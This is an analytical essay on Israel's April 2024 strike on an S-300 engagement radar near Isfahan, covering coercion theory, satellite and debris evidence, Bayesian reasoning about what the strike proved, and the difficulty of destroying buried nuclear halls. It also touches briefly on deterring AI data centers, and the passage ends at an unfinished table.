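# Israel's April 2024 strike on an air-defense radar at Isfahan as a demonstration of reach

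## The April 2024 crisis and the basic ideas of coercion

In April 2024 Israel and Iran attacked each other directly, after four decades of fighting mostly through proxies, allies and covert operations. On 1 April Israel bombed a building in Iran's diplomatic compound in Damascus. Iran responded on the night of 13–14 April by launching more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. On 19 April Israel hit an air-defense radar near the Iranian city of Isfahan but did not attack the nuclear sites nearby, and the exchange stopped for the time being.

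Many analysts took that last, very small attack as a message that Israel could have struck the nuclear sites and had decided not to. A demonstration strike is a small attack meant mainly to show what the attacker could do next, rather than to destroy an important military target. Whether it works depends on what the other side concludes from it, which depends on what the two governments have already done and said to each other.

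### From Damascus to the night of 13 April

The building in Damascus was a consular annex next to the Iranian embassy. Among the dead was Mohammad Reza Zahedi, a senior commander in the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that works with allied militias abroad. The raid killed three Guards generals and four other officers, according to *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran*, a briefing from the United States Institute of Peace's Iran Primer. Other tallies put the dead at sixteen, including eight officers, a woman and her son. Iran vowed to retaliate. Its leaders probably felt they had to show their own public and elites that nobody could attack the country with impunity, according to *Assessing Israel’s Strike on Iran*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

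Iran took twelve days to retaliate and did not hide that it would. It said through diplomatic channels that it did not want a full-scale war. Through the Swiss embassy in Tehran, which represents American interests there, it also warned the United States that it would attack American bases in the region if Washington backed Israel. Iran's foreign minister said that the neighboring states hosting those bases had 72 hours' notice of the attack, though those governments disagree about how much they were told and when. The United States, France, Germany and Britain told Iran not to attack, and Israel said that an attack could bring a direct Israeli response on Iranian soil. On 11 April General Michael Kurilla, the head of American forces in the Middle East, went to Israel to coordinate its air defense with that of its partners.

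The attack came two nights later. The Israeli military counted about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, most of them from Iran, with allied groups in Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen joining in. A news agency close to the Guards described a saturation plan in which slow drones would keep Israel's interceptors busy and the missiles would follow. Iran's chief of staff named two main targets, the Nevatim air base in the Negev desert, from which he said Israel had flown the Damascus raid, and an intelligence post on Mount Hermon. CSIS calls it the first direct attack launched against Israel from Iranian soil.

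Few of Iran's roughly 320 weapons got through. Israel put the interception rate at 99 percent. American, British, French and Jordanian aircraft helped, and American forces alone reported destroying more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles. The 99 percent figure is probably a little high, since an American official said that at least nine missiles, or nearly 3 percent of the weapons, had struck two Israeli air bases. If all nine were ballistic missiles, about one in thirteen of the ballistic missiles Iran fired got through. Still, the damage was minor, and Nevatim kept operating. A missile fragment seriously injured a seven-year-old Bedouin girl, and 31 other people had light injuries or needed treatment for anxiety. Iran did little harm, but Israel had had help from several foreign air forces and days to prepare, and it could not be sure of having both the next time.

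Iran's envoy to the United Nations said the next day that his government considered the attack over. Israel's leaders disagreed about how to respond. CSIS reports that Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot, two members of the war cabinet, had argued for a counterattack while the drones and missiles were still in the air. Itamar Ben-Gvir, the far-right national security minister, wanted a crushing blow. The war cabinet reportedly considered options that included strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. The Iran Primer recounts that the cabinet shelved the most severe options after a call from President Biden on 14 April.

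Israel faced a hard choice. If it did nothing, Iran would have fired some 300 weapons at it without suffering any consequences at home, and might reasonably expect to get away with it again. A heavy strike would punish Iran, but it would also put Iranian leaders under the same pressure to be seen to hit back that they had faced after Damascus, and they might do so with less warning and fewer drones.

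### What lies in Isfahan province

Isfahan province, in central Iran, contains many of the sites that Iran's government would least want to lose. The enrichment plant at Natanz is about 100 kilometers north of the city of Isfahan. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to a low level can fuel a reactor, but further enrichment makes it usable in a bomb, which is why Israel has long worried about Natanz. The Isfahan Nuclear Technology Center, a research complex, is about 20 kilometers south of the city. CSIS describes both sites as central to Iran's nuclear program. The city also has a major air base, and the province has a missile production complex outside the city.

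Isfahan and the nuclear sites in the area are deep inside Iran, and Natanz is about 1,000 miles from Israel. Iran protects the area with the S-300, a Russian-made long-range system that is its most advanced air defense. The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency also places S-300 batteries in Tehran, the capital, and in Bushehr on the Gulf coast, which suggests that Iran considers Isfahan a similarly important place to defend. A missile that lands near the city is close to an air base and within reach of the nuclear sites, so Iranian officials have to work out which of these the attacker had in mind.

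### Coercion and the power to hurt

The vocabulary for this sort of bargaining comes largely from *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book by the American economist Thomas Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to the same book. Coercion means using threatened harm to change what another state does. Schelling's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes making someone give you what you want from taking it by brute force. In one of his examples, a bulldozer can go through an intersection whatever the other drivers want. An ordinary car gets its turn because the other drivers would rather avoid a collision, so the method doesn't work against a vehicle with nobody in it.

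Schelling argues that brute force succeeds when a state uses it, while the power to hurt succeeds best when a state holds it in reserve, because the expectation of more damage makes people comply. He concedes that the other side often learns of that power only by seeing some of it used. In the Mexican-American War of the 1840s, American forces shelled the port of Vera Cruz until it surrendered. When they later took Mexico City, they did not have to explain what they could do to it, because the Mexican government already knew. A demonstration strike aims at the same effect with a tiny fraction of the violence, but it is far from clear how small a strike can be and still achieve it.

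Coercion can work only if the coercer knows what the adversary values and the adversary knows which behavior will bring the harm and which will avert it. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed. If giving way would be worse for the adversary than the threatened damage, no bargain is possible, however impressive the weapons are.

### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

Deterrence means threatening harm to keep a state from starting something. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling gives the example of a driver who blocks another car by placing his own in its way. He then needs to do nothing more, and the other driver decides whether there will be a crash. The threat needs no deadline because it holds as long as the car stays there. Israel's warning to Iran in early April, which failed, was also a deterrent threat, but a weaker one, because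 Israel would still have to decide to act after Iran had fired.

Compellence, Schelling's term, is threatening harm to make a state stop or reverse something it is already doing. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against their allies' wishes, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told the French leader, Charles de Gaulle, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The threat worked because the army depended completely on those supplies. It also had other features that compellence usually needs. Truman had to act first and keep up the pressure until the French moved, his demand was exact, and he could resume the supplies as soon as they complied.

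Most demands of this kind are less clear-cut. Schelling points out that "stop where you are" is clear enough, but "go back" leaves open how far. Deadlines are also difficult to set, because the other side cannot comply if the deadline is too short and has little reason to act if it is too long. He also warns that a threat meant to stop something already under way is much like compellence, even when the state making it prefers to call it deterrence.

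How to interpret the Isfahan strike depends on what Israel wanted Iran to do. If Israel wanted Iran not to fire another salvo, Iran could comply by doing nothing, without admitting that anyone had forced it. A demand to stop enriching uranium would have required Iran to reverse a large program in which it had invested heavily. Israel would have had to state that demand clearly, set some kind of deadline, and have a way to check that Iran had complied.

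Scholars disagree about why compellence is harder than deterrence. Schelling's explanation was mostly mechanical. It is simpler to commit yourself to standing firm than to arrange a charge that you cannot call off. In *Robert Jervis*, a survey of the international politics scholar's work, Snyder records an objection from Alexander George and others, who thought an attacker could get around this difficulty with controlled pressure or a series of small steps. Jervis offered a reason that does not depend on such tactics. People will usually run greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so the side defending what it already has should be more stubborn. He was writing about nuclear standoffs, but the point seems to apply to a state asked to give up a prized program.

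A threat also needs an assurance, stated or implied, that a state which complies will not be struck anyway. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he believes that standing still will keep him alive. Schelling had learned this at home, where he sometimes relied on the vague threat of his anger to keep his children in order. The threat was making some impression on one of them until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already," which meant that behaving would not keep the child out of trouble.

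Deterrent threats tend to supply their own assurance, because each day that nobody crosses the line and nobody shoots confirms the deal. Compellent threats leave the victim unsure what will happen after he complies. If he moves back a mile, he may face a demand to move back another. Blackmailers have the same difficulty reassuring their victims. A lack of assurance can make a threat fail, and can even provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, because a state that expects to be attacked regardless has a motive to strike first.

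### Signals and indices

Threats and assurances work only if the other side believes them, and any government can claim to be strong or promise restraint. Jervis addressed this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal, in his sense, is something a state says or does to convey its intentions, and a bluffer can sometimes send it as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence that a state can't fake, because faking it would take too great a sacrifice or because it is tied too closely to what the state is or can do. Snyder notes that political scientists now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals." Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how governments judge their adversaries, explains that states with good or bad intentions can both take an action that requires no sacrifice, so an observer can't learn from it which kind of state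 he is facing.

Suppose an air force flies to a rival's largest dam and drops paint on it. An announcement that "we can hit your dam" would be a signal, but the paint is an index, because an air force that could not get to the dam could not have put it there. The paint proves reach, which is the ability to get a weapon through defenses to a chosen place. It does not prove that a real bomb would breach the concrete, and it is weak evidence on whether the government would ever order the pilots back with one. It also reveals a gap in the defenses, which the dam's owner can then try to close. States are usually reluctant to give away that kind of information without getting something in return.

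Restraint is much harder to prove this way. An attacker that strikes near nuclear sites but leaves them intact may be holding back, but it may also be unable to destroy them or planning to return later. It can do little to show that it is holding back except behave consistently for a long time.

Leaders have to interpret even a good index. In a 2013 article, Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American leaders judged Soviet intentions under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and how British leaders judged those of Nazi Germany. She found that leaders often interpreted costly actions to fit their existing expectations, or overlooked them in favor of more vivid evidence, such as an impression from a personal meeting. Those who began with a hawkish view of the adversary were less likely to accept a reassuring act as sincere, even a costly one. Because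 she studied judgments about long-term intentions, her finding bears more on Israel's restraint than on its demonstrated ability to hit a target. An Iranian official who was already sure that Israel meant to destroy the nuclear program could interpret a strike that spared it as a rehearsal for attacking it.

The Isfahan strike raises two questions. The first is what Israel communicated about its reach and its restraint, and whether Iran's later actions fit either message. The second is whether the same method could work near an AI data center, a building or campus of specialized chips that companies and governments use to train or run large AI models. Strategists have already proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state using Israel's method would hit something small near the data center,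 leave the chips alone, and hope that the rival changed course without retaliating.

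## What was hit at Isfahan, and how it is known

Israel did not announce the attack of 19 April, and Iranian officials said publicly that their air defenses had shot down a few small drones. Most of what outsiders know comes from satellite images, missile parts that fell in Iraq, and anonymous officials. The evidence is good on what Israel hit and how badly, but weaker on which weapon it used and how many it fired.

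### The night of the strike

The first attack that night was in Syria. The Syrian defense ministry reported that Israel had hit air defense positions in southern Syria at 19:55 Washington time on 18 April, which was 3:25 a.m. on 19 April in Iran. Local media named a radar battalion in Daraa province as one of the targets. *Iran Update, April 19, 2024* (Jhaveri, Tyson and colleagues, 2024), a daily bulletin from two Washington research groups, put the Syrian strike about 90 minutes before the first confirmation of a strike on Iran. Israel probably wanted to disable radars that might have tracked its jets flying east, though the timing could be a coincidence, because Israel had bombed Daraa before in response to rocket fire.

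The jets released their missiles outside Iranian airspace, over Syria or Iraq. The boosters, rocket motors that drop away once they burn out, fell south of Baghdad. At least one missile reached the Eighth Shekari Air Base, next to Isfahan's airport, and hit the engagement radar of an S-300 battery. Iranian air defenses opened fire, and the authorities grounded commercial flights across much of the country. Some accounts put the strike at 5:23 a.m. Iranian time, which looks too late because the confirmation came at about 4:55 on Jhaveri and colleagues' timeline.

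Air defenses also fired at something over Tabriz, a northwestern city about 500 miles from Isfahan. Iranian officials told The New York Times that Israel had attempted a separate attack there, while media close to the Revolutionary Guards reported no harm to the city's facilities. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), a review of air defense in the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, reports that Israel hit several targets in Iran that April but names only the Isfahan radar.

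### What an engagement radar does

Iran International's *Iran's Air Defense System Hit, New Satellite Image Shows* (2024) describes four kinds of vehicle in an S-300 battery. A surveillance radar searches the sky for aircraft and missiles. A command vehicle identifies a target and orders the launch. An engagement radar then tracks the target closely and guides the interceptors to it. Six launch vehicles stand around the engagement radar.

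The battery depends on its single engagement radar to guide missiles, because a search radar watches a large volume of sky and can't locate any one aircraft precisely enough. Without the engagement radar, the crew may still see an attacker coming and have loaded launchers, but they can't guide the missiles they fire. CSIS judged that the Isfahan battery would be ineffective until Iran installed a new engagement radar. The radar also limits the battery to guiding twelve missiles against six targets at once. A full set of six launchers, with four missiles each, would hold 24 missiles, twice as many as the battery can guide at one time.

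Western analysts call the radar Flap Lid or Tomb Stone, NATO's names for versions of the Russian 30N6. They disagree about which version stood at Isfahan, but the versions do the same job. Iran had only four S-300 batteries. According to ABC News' *Satellite photos suggest Iran air defense radar struck in Isfahan*, Iran and Russia agreed on an $800 million sale of the batteries in 2007, Moscow suspended it three years later under American and Israeli pressure, and deliveries went ahead only after the 2015 nuclear deal. CSIS calls the radar replaceable, but Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran and Russia at the Carnegie Endowment, told ABC News that Iran would probably need Russian help to repair it.

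A senior American official described the target as part of the defenses of Natanz, the enrichment plant to the north. CSIS puts the plant about 100 kilometers away, Iran International 150, and Jhaveri and colleagues 170, while a figure of 105 also circulates. The straight-line distance is about 109 kilometers from the airport's runway, at roughly 32.75° north and 51.86° east, to the plant, at 33.72° north and 51.73° east. Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's (Not So) Integrated Air Defenses at Natanz* (2025) gives coordinates for an Iranian radar just east of the plant, about 112 kilometers from the runway. The two larger figures may be driving distances or measurements from a different starting point.

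Even at 170 kilometers, Natanz would be within the S-300's range of up to 200 kilometers, so the battery could help defend the plant whichever distance is right. It could do so only against aircraft flying fairly high, because the mountains in between and the curve of the Earth would hide low ones.

### Satellite images of the site

The earliest evidence of damage came from a radar satellite, which makes images from radio waves instead of light. According to a BBC Verify article reprinted by The Namibian, this method works at night and through cloud and can show damage to vehicles and buildings, but it cannot show burn marks because it does not capture color. The company Umbra Space had imaged the S-300 site this way on 15 April, giving analysts a baseline. The BBC's *Israel Iran attack* reported that an Umbra image taken after the strike showed damage and debris around one component, probably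 a radar, which had also moved slightly.

Chris Biggers, a former US government imagery analyst, saw damage to the battery in an image taken at 6:48 UTC (10:18 in Iran) on the morning of the strike. CNN found no large craters or destroyed buildings in an Umbra image that it said was taken at 10:18 local time, almost certainly the same image. CNN was checking whether the air base had suffered extensive damage, which it had not, while Biggers was looking at a single vehicle.

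A blurry optical image from Planet Labs showed a scorch mark in the same place. The match between two kinds of sensor with different weaknesses is strong evidence that something burned there, but it does not show what started the fire.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows nuclear programs, then released sharper Airbus images from 19 and 20 April. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tried to cover up damage of alleged Israeli strikes* (2024), the institute thought that the vehicle carrying the radar had been hit and probably caught fire. Marks nearby looked like fluid used to put out the fire, and someone had later covered the wreck. Four launchers stood at the site. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute, another research group, examined a separate image for Iran International and also found the engagement radar destroyed and the launchers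 apparently intact.

Analysts argued for some days over whether Israel had damaged or destroyed the radar, according to The National's *New satellite images show scorched Iranian defence base after reported Israeli strike* (2024). CSIS concluded that it was "probably destroyed." Later writers are more certain, which is reasonable because the pictures show a burned and covered vehicle, and radar electronics are unlikely to survive such a fire.

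*Images disprove claims Iran's air defenses were damaged in suspected Israeli attacks* (2024), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, called the dark patch in the first Planet image the radar's shadow. The image was blurry enough that this was not absurd, but a shadow would not explain the debris that a radar satellite picked up or the extinguisher fluid sprayed there. IRNA also cited a clearer Planet image, from 22 April, as proof that the battery's radars were unharmed. An undamaged radar probably was there by then, because Iran had brought in another one.

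### The radar that appeared the next day

CSIS noticed the replacement, which seemed to be in position within a day of the attack, but could not identify the vehicle from commercial images. It might have been another engagement radar, in which case the battery could perhaps fight again. Or it might have been a 96L6E, a search radar that NATO calls Cheese Board. In that case the battery would have been unable to fire, but Iran could still have claimed that nothing had happened.

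Even a perfect overhead photograph could not have shown whether the battery worked. An analyst can see a vehicle's shape and where it is parked, but not whether the crew has connected it to the command post or whether it can guide a missile. Intercepted radio emissions would be better evidence, but the public analyses relied on pictures.

Biggers later identified the new vehicle as a Cheese Board, which is not interchangeable with the old type, using images he shared with The Economist (*How Iran covered up the damage from Israel's strikes*, 2024). "It's a case of denial and deception," he said. The institute that released the Airbus images was more cautious, but it also thought the new vehicle was a different type. Israel National News, summarizing the Economist's report, adds that Iran kept the launch canisters upright as if they were ready to fire. The site was therefore very likely out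 of action on 20 April, though images from that one week can't show how long this lasted.

The location of the rest of the battery is less clear. Biggers said on the day that its other components had left the site, and ABC News reports him as saying that Iran had apparently moved them before the attack. Israel National News describes the move as a precaution against a second strike, which would mean it happened after the first. Nobody lists the missing vehicles. If they included the search radar and the command vehicle, and if Iran moved them before the attack, the battery could not defend itself when the missiles arrived, and the hit would be a poorer test of the S-300 than it first appears.

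### Missile parts in Iraq

Sabereen News, an outlet with links to Iraqi Shia militias, posted photographs of large missile segments on social media. Officials familiar with the operation separately told NBC News that part of a missile body had come down outside Baghdad. Some experts thought the segments were most likely spent motors from Israel's Blue Sparrow missile, and early Pentagon assessments also suggested this, according to a report carried by the website Today in the Markets.

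The Israeli company Rafael designed Blue Sparrow as a target that aircraft launch so missile defense crews can practice on it. OSMP, an online catalog in which specialists identify munitions, lists the debris as Blue Sparrow only tentatively. It says the missile can carry either an explosive or an inert warhead, and suggests that Israel may have developed a version for hitting targets on the ground. TWZ's *Mystery Weapon Appears In Iraqi Field After Israeli Strike* says the parts more likely came from ROCKS, a related missile, or another member of the same family. The family therefore seems fairly certain, but the exact model is still a guess. Army Recognition's *Israel may have employed Blue Sparrow air-launched missiles* reports that similar boosters turned up again in Iraq after Israeli strikes in 2025 and February 2026. This makes it more likely that Israel uses such missiles in combat,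 but it doesn't identify the one that hit Isfahan.

Israeli media named a different weapon, the supersonic Rampage. It has a much shorter range than the Sparrow missiles, and Isfahan is nearly 400 kilometers from the nearest point in Iraq, so the Rampage fits poorly with a launch from outside Iran. ABC News described the debris as the remains of "surface-to-air" missiles, probably a slip for "air-to-surface," since the same article treats the debris as a sign of stand-off missiles, which aircraft release far from the target. Surface-to-air missiles would mean that someone in Iraq had been firing at targets in the air, as an official from one Iranian-backed militia claimed.

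The debris also shows roughly which direction the missiles came from. According to Defence Security Asia's *Did Israeli Fighter Jets Launch "Empty" Missiles at Iran Yesterday?*, farmers found pieces of two boosters near Latifiya and Al-Aziziya in Iraq. Both places are almost due west of Isfahan, about 630 to 700 kilometers away, on a line that runs back toward southern Syria. The jets may have fired from farther west than Iraq, because a booster lands some way ahead of the release point and Sparrow missiles can fly up to 2,000 kilometers. The debris is compatible with a launch from Syrian airspace, for which CSIS cites evidence, and with the account of unnamed American officials, who said the jets fired over Iraq.

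If both boosters fell that night, there were at least two missiles, more than the single missile in some early reports. A senior American official told ABC News that the jets fired three, Jhaveri and colleagues write "at least three," and the Economist reports "several." Yet analysts describe only one burned patch. The other missiles could have hit the same vehicle, landed in open ground, or flown as decoys. They may not have carried explosives, as Defence Security Asia's headline suggests. A heavy missile with an inert warhead would wreck a truck without digging much of a crater, which would fit CNN's observation. A small explosive warhead would also fit it.

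It is still unclear whether Israel also used drones. Iranian officials said that air defenses shot down three quadcopters over Isfahan, and the foreign minister compared them to children's toys. Nadimi answered that toy quadcopters could not have done that much damage. He is probably right about toys, but Israel had used small drones carrying explosives inside Iran before. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli weapons damaged Iranian air defenses without detection* reported the long-range missiles as certain but, a day later, still left open whether drones had played a part. The boosters are good evidence of missiles, but they don't rule out drones launched at the same time from inside Iran.

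### Officials and inspectors

Unnamed American officials gave details that satellite images could not show, such as how many missiles the jets fired and their intended target. Outsiders cannot check these claims directly, and the US government had an interest in presenting the attack as small and finished, but the burned radar and the boosters in Iraq support the main points of the officials' account.

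Anonymous Iranian officials told The New York Times that the radar belonged to an S-300 system, while their government was denying any damage. People who contradict their own government on an embarrassing point have less obvious reason to invent what they say. Officials said very little on the record, and those in Israel were under a gag order. Italy's foreign minister, who was hosting a G7 meeting on the day of the strike, told reporters that Israel had informed the United States "at the last minute."

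The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, confirmed on 19 April that there was no damage to Iran's nuclear sites. This is the most reliable official statement of the day, because the agency inspects those sites and has no stake in how well the S-300 performed. However, it covers only the outcome, since the agency could not know whether Israel had considered hitting the sites and decided against it.

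### Later disclosures

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged the attack in a speech to parliament on 18 November 2024. Jewish Insider (2024) quotes him as saying that Israel had destroyed one of four S-300 batteries "around Tehran" in April. His statement confirms that Israel carried out the strike, but his description is imprecise. Isfahan is about 320 kilometers south of Tehran, and the April images show the loss of a radar, with launchers still standing around it.

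Netanyahu and American officials also said that Israel had destroyed the other three S-300 batteries in October 2024. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found little hard evidence for this, although most of the S-300 sites were empty after the October strikes. Arms Control Wonk's *Whither the Iranian S-300?*, a post written after the June 2025 war, points out that officials who call a battery destroyed rarely say whether they mean its launchers or only its radars. It describes the Isfahan engagement radar as clearly destroyed but says it is unclear whether the battery could still operate without it. Grajewski had reported that in February 2025 Iran showed an S-300 firing with an Iranian-made radar. If the demonstration reflected a real capability, Iran could partly compensate for the loss.

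Mahmoud Mousavi, a senior officer in Iran's regular military, conceded after the June 2025 war that the fighting had damaged some air defenses and that Iran could not hide it. He was not referring to the April 2024 strike at Isfahan.

Some S-300 launchers did survive. The Arms Control Wonk post identifies two apparent launchers, possibly decoys, at sites near Tehran, with none of the system's Russian radars nearby. In April 2026 the Israeli military released video of a missile closing on another apparent S-300 launcher. In *Israeli airstrike takes out apparent S-300 launcher*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, Binnie traced that launcher to a base south of Tehran. The launcher's four canisters were raised to fire, and he saw no radar in the clip.

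## What the strike proved about reaching the nuclear sites

Soon after the strike, The Jerusalem Post wrote that Israel had meant to show how vulnerable Iran's nuclear sites were, and that it could do the same again at any time.

That account combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that Israel could get a missile through the defenses around Isfahan. The second is that it could keep doing so even once the defenders were expecting it. The third, which Iran's leaders had most reason to fear, is that it could destroy the nuclear sites. A burned radar is good evidence that Israel could reach Isfahan and weaker evidence that it could do so repeatedly. It is hardly any evidence that Israel could destroy the nuclear sites, because a vehicle parked in the open has little in common with an underground hall of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

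### Getting through once and getting through again

Nicole Grajewski told ABC News in April 2024 that the strike showed Israel could penetrate Iran's air defenses, and she called its precision "quite remarkable." She seems right, at least about Isfahan. The nuclear research complex south of the city has many buildings above ground, and a missile accurate enough to hit one vehicle could almost certainly have hit one of those. The strike is weaker evidence about the enrichment plant at Natanz, where Iran had other defenses, and weaker still about the one at Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain in Qom province.

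Whether Israel could repeat the strike is harder to establish, because one success can be luck. A senior American official reported three missiles, and analysts found one burned patch. If each missile had only a 30 percent chance of getting through and hitting the radar, at least one of the three would still hit about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). The damage is therefore consistent with very good missiles or with fairly poor ones fired together.

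Israel also chose the night, the route and the target, and it had probably knocked out radars in Syria first. After being surprised once, Iran could move its batteries, keep their crews on alert and watch the western approaches more closely. But the strike also weakened the area's defenses, so a second attack there would probably have been easier than the first until Iran repaired the radar.

A sustained campaign would have needed more than the strike demonstrated. In Israeli defense thinking, air superiority has long been a precondition for continuing offensive air operations, according to a paper from Australia's Air and Space Power Centre (2026). Air superiority means that an air force can operate without serious enemy interference. In April 2024 the Israeli jets fired from outside Iran and went home, so the strike did not test whether they could keep operating over Iran.

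### How much one hit should change a belief

How much the hit should have changed Iranian planners' minds depends on what they already believed and how surprising the hit was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact size of the change. The figures in the example below are invented for illustration.

Suppose Iranian planners had put the chance that Israel could reliably penetrate their defenses at 60 percent. Suppose also that an undetected hit was 80 percent likely if Israel could do so and 20 percent likely if it could not.

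- Reliable penetration, and a hit: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48
- No reliable penetration, and a hit anyway: 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08
- Belief in reliable penetration after the hit: 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08) ≈ 86 percent

A failed attack would have lowered the belief from 60 percent to about 27 percent by the same arithmetic. Israel therefore risked its reputation, which is part of why the success was informative.

Suppose the planners had put only a 30 percent chance on Israel being able to destroy the buried halls. An air force that can do that probably has good missiles too, so a hit on the radar is slightly more likely if Israel has that ability, say 60 percent, compared with 50 percent if it doesn't.

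- Able to destroy the halls, and a hit: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18
- Unable to destroy them, and a hit: 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35
- Belief in destruction after the hit: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.35) ≈ 34 percent

The difference arises because the hit is four times as likely if the penetration claim is true rather than false, but only 1.2 times as likely if the destruction claim is. More radar hits would add little support for the destruction claim. Even if the planners counted each one as independent evidence, which is generous, Israel would have to hit five radars before they gave that claim more than a 50 percent chance of being true.

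The 86 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If Israel fired several missiles, or if the battery was not fully working that night, a hit was fairly likely even without reliable penetration. Raising the chance of such a hit from 20 to 50 percent lowers the figure to about 71 percent. "Undetected" is also an assumption, since Iranian air defenses did open fire that night. Iran's commanders presumably knew whether the radar was on and whether its crew saw anything coming, so they could judge this better than outsiders.

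### What Iran already knew from sabotage

Another objection is that 60 percent is much too low a starting point, because Israel had been reaching Iranian nuclear sites for years. An explosion in 2020 badly damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* calls it suspected Israeli sabotage, while Hindustan Times' *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges Into Pickaxe Mountain*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, calls it only a possible act of sabotage. Iran's nuclear chief announced an underground replacement the same year, so the government apparently already thought a surface building at Natanz was too exposed. If its planners were 95 percent sure of Israel's reach before the 2024 strike, the hit would have raised that only to about 99 percent.

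Sabotage and air attack test different defenses. A saboteur gets in through a gate, a supplier or a recruit, and an air-defense battery can't stop him. After the explosion at Natanz, Iranian officials could tighten security and still believe that the S-300s would stop a missile. That was harder to believe after a missile fired from outside the country burned the radar of an S-300, their best air-defense system.

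Iran's public story fits this reply fairly well. Officials blamed quadcopters, which have to take off close to their target, so the attack looked more like sabotage than a failure of the country's air defenses. In private, an official who wanted to keep trusting the S-300 could still argue that the battery may have been incomplete that night. The reply is convincing about reach through the air, but it doesn't apply to the buried halls.

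### What it takes to destroy a buried hall

Burial protects a hall by putting soil, concrete or rock between it and the explosion. To get through, a bomb must be heavy, with a narrow, very strong steel case and a fuze that delays detonation until the bomb is deep in the ground. An explosion on the surface loses most of its force to the air.

Fordow is reportedly at least 80 meters deep, according to CSIS. The halls at Natanz are evidently much shallower, since bombs that Israel already owned damaged them in June 2025.

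The missile that hit Isfahan was probably one of the Sparrow family or its relative ROCKS. *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account of the June 2025 campaign, puts the heaviest ROCKS warhead in the 1,000-pound class. With that warhead, the missile flies about 250 kilometers, too short for a launch from Iraq. A missile launched from farther away must devote more of its weight to fuel or carry a lighter warhead. It hits faster than a falling bomb, which makes up for some of the difference in weight, but not enough to penetrate tens of meters of rock.

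Penetrating bombs are much heavier. FPRI describes a 2,000-pound bomb in Israeli service that can go through more than six feet (1.8 meters) of reinforced concrete. The heaviest penetrator Israel had was the American-made GBU-28, a 5,000-pound bomb that can go through more than 22 feet (6.7 meters) of reinforced concrete or 100 feet (30 meters) of earth. The American GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator weighs 30,000 pounds and carries about 5,000 pounds of explosive. CSIS puts its reported penetration at 60 meters, less than the depth of Fordow.

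Delivering the bombs is also a problem, because an aircraft has to carry a GBU-28 or a MOP most of the way to the target, within range of any defenses still working there. TWZ's *The Misconception That Air Supremacy Has Been Achieved Over Iran*, written during the 2026 war, makes the same point about the American switch from stand-off missiles to bombs, which exposed aircraft to mobile air defenses. Destroying a buried hall therefore requires crewed aircraft over the site, while Israel demonstrated that it could reach Isfahan with a missile from another country. Israel had no MOPs, and only the American B-2 bomber can deliver them in combat.

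Even with the right bomb, one hit is rarely enough. CSIS explains that the Americans dropped MOPs in pairs at Fordow, so that the second bomb fell into the hole made by the first and exploded deeper. The crews aimed at ventilation shafts, which led the blast down into a hall that the bombs might not have reached through solid rock. The attackers must therefore have known a good deal about the plant's layout, possibly from blueprints. Iran tried to protect the shafts by covering them with concrete shortly before the attack. Weiss (2026) recounts in *B-2 pilots reveal how Israeli strikes cleared path for US attack* that American planners then had to change the bombing sequence so that the first aircraft would break the concrete.

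A much smaller attack can still do harm. Centrifuges need a steady supply of electricity, and much of the equipment that supplied Natanz stood above ground. After Israel destroyed that equipment in June 2025, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges in the buried hall. A missile like the one used at Isfahan could plausibly have hit a substation in 2024. If the aim is to put the site out of action for some months rather than destroy it, the radar strike was somewhat better evidence than the calculation above suggests. But the hall would survive, and Iran could repair the power supply and install new centrifuges.

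### The 2025 campaign

In June 2025 Israel showed that it could repeatedly penetrate Iran's air defenses. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), about 200 fighters fired more than 330 weapons at over 100 targets in the opening attacks. Israel flew about 1,500 sorties in twelve days and lost no crewed aircraft. A separate FPRI study of air defense found that Iran had only one destroyed Israeli drone and an American cruise missile that had probably crashed on its way to Isfahan to show for its efforts.

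The April 2024 strike did not prove all of this by itself. The same study suggests that the loss of S-300s played a major part in Iran's failure, and that Israel had been wearing down the defenses for over a year, beginning with the Isfahan radar. Israel also relied on agents in Iran, surprise, and stealthy F-35s that flew ahead to warn other aircraft about missile batteries, none of which could be seen from the burned vehicle at Isfahan.

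Other weaknesses had little to do with the S-300. Analysts at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies examined footage from an air-defense command center near Natanz and concluded that Iran's early-warning radars and missile batteries were poorly connected, so crews lost time passing information between systems. If this was already true in 2024, Iranian planners had good reason to expect more hits whatever happened at Isfahan.

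The results depended heavily on how each site was protected. The table is based on FPRI's account, and the depth of Fordow comes from CSIS.

| Site | Protection | Israeli strikes | American strikes on 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
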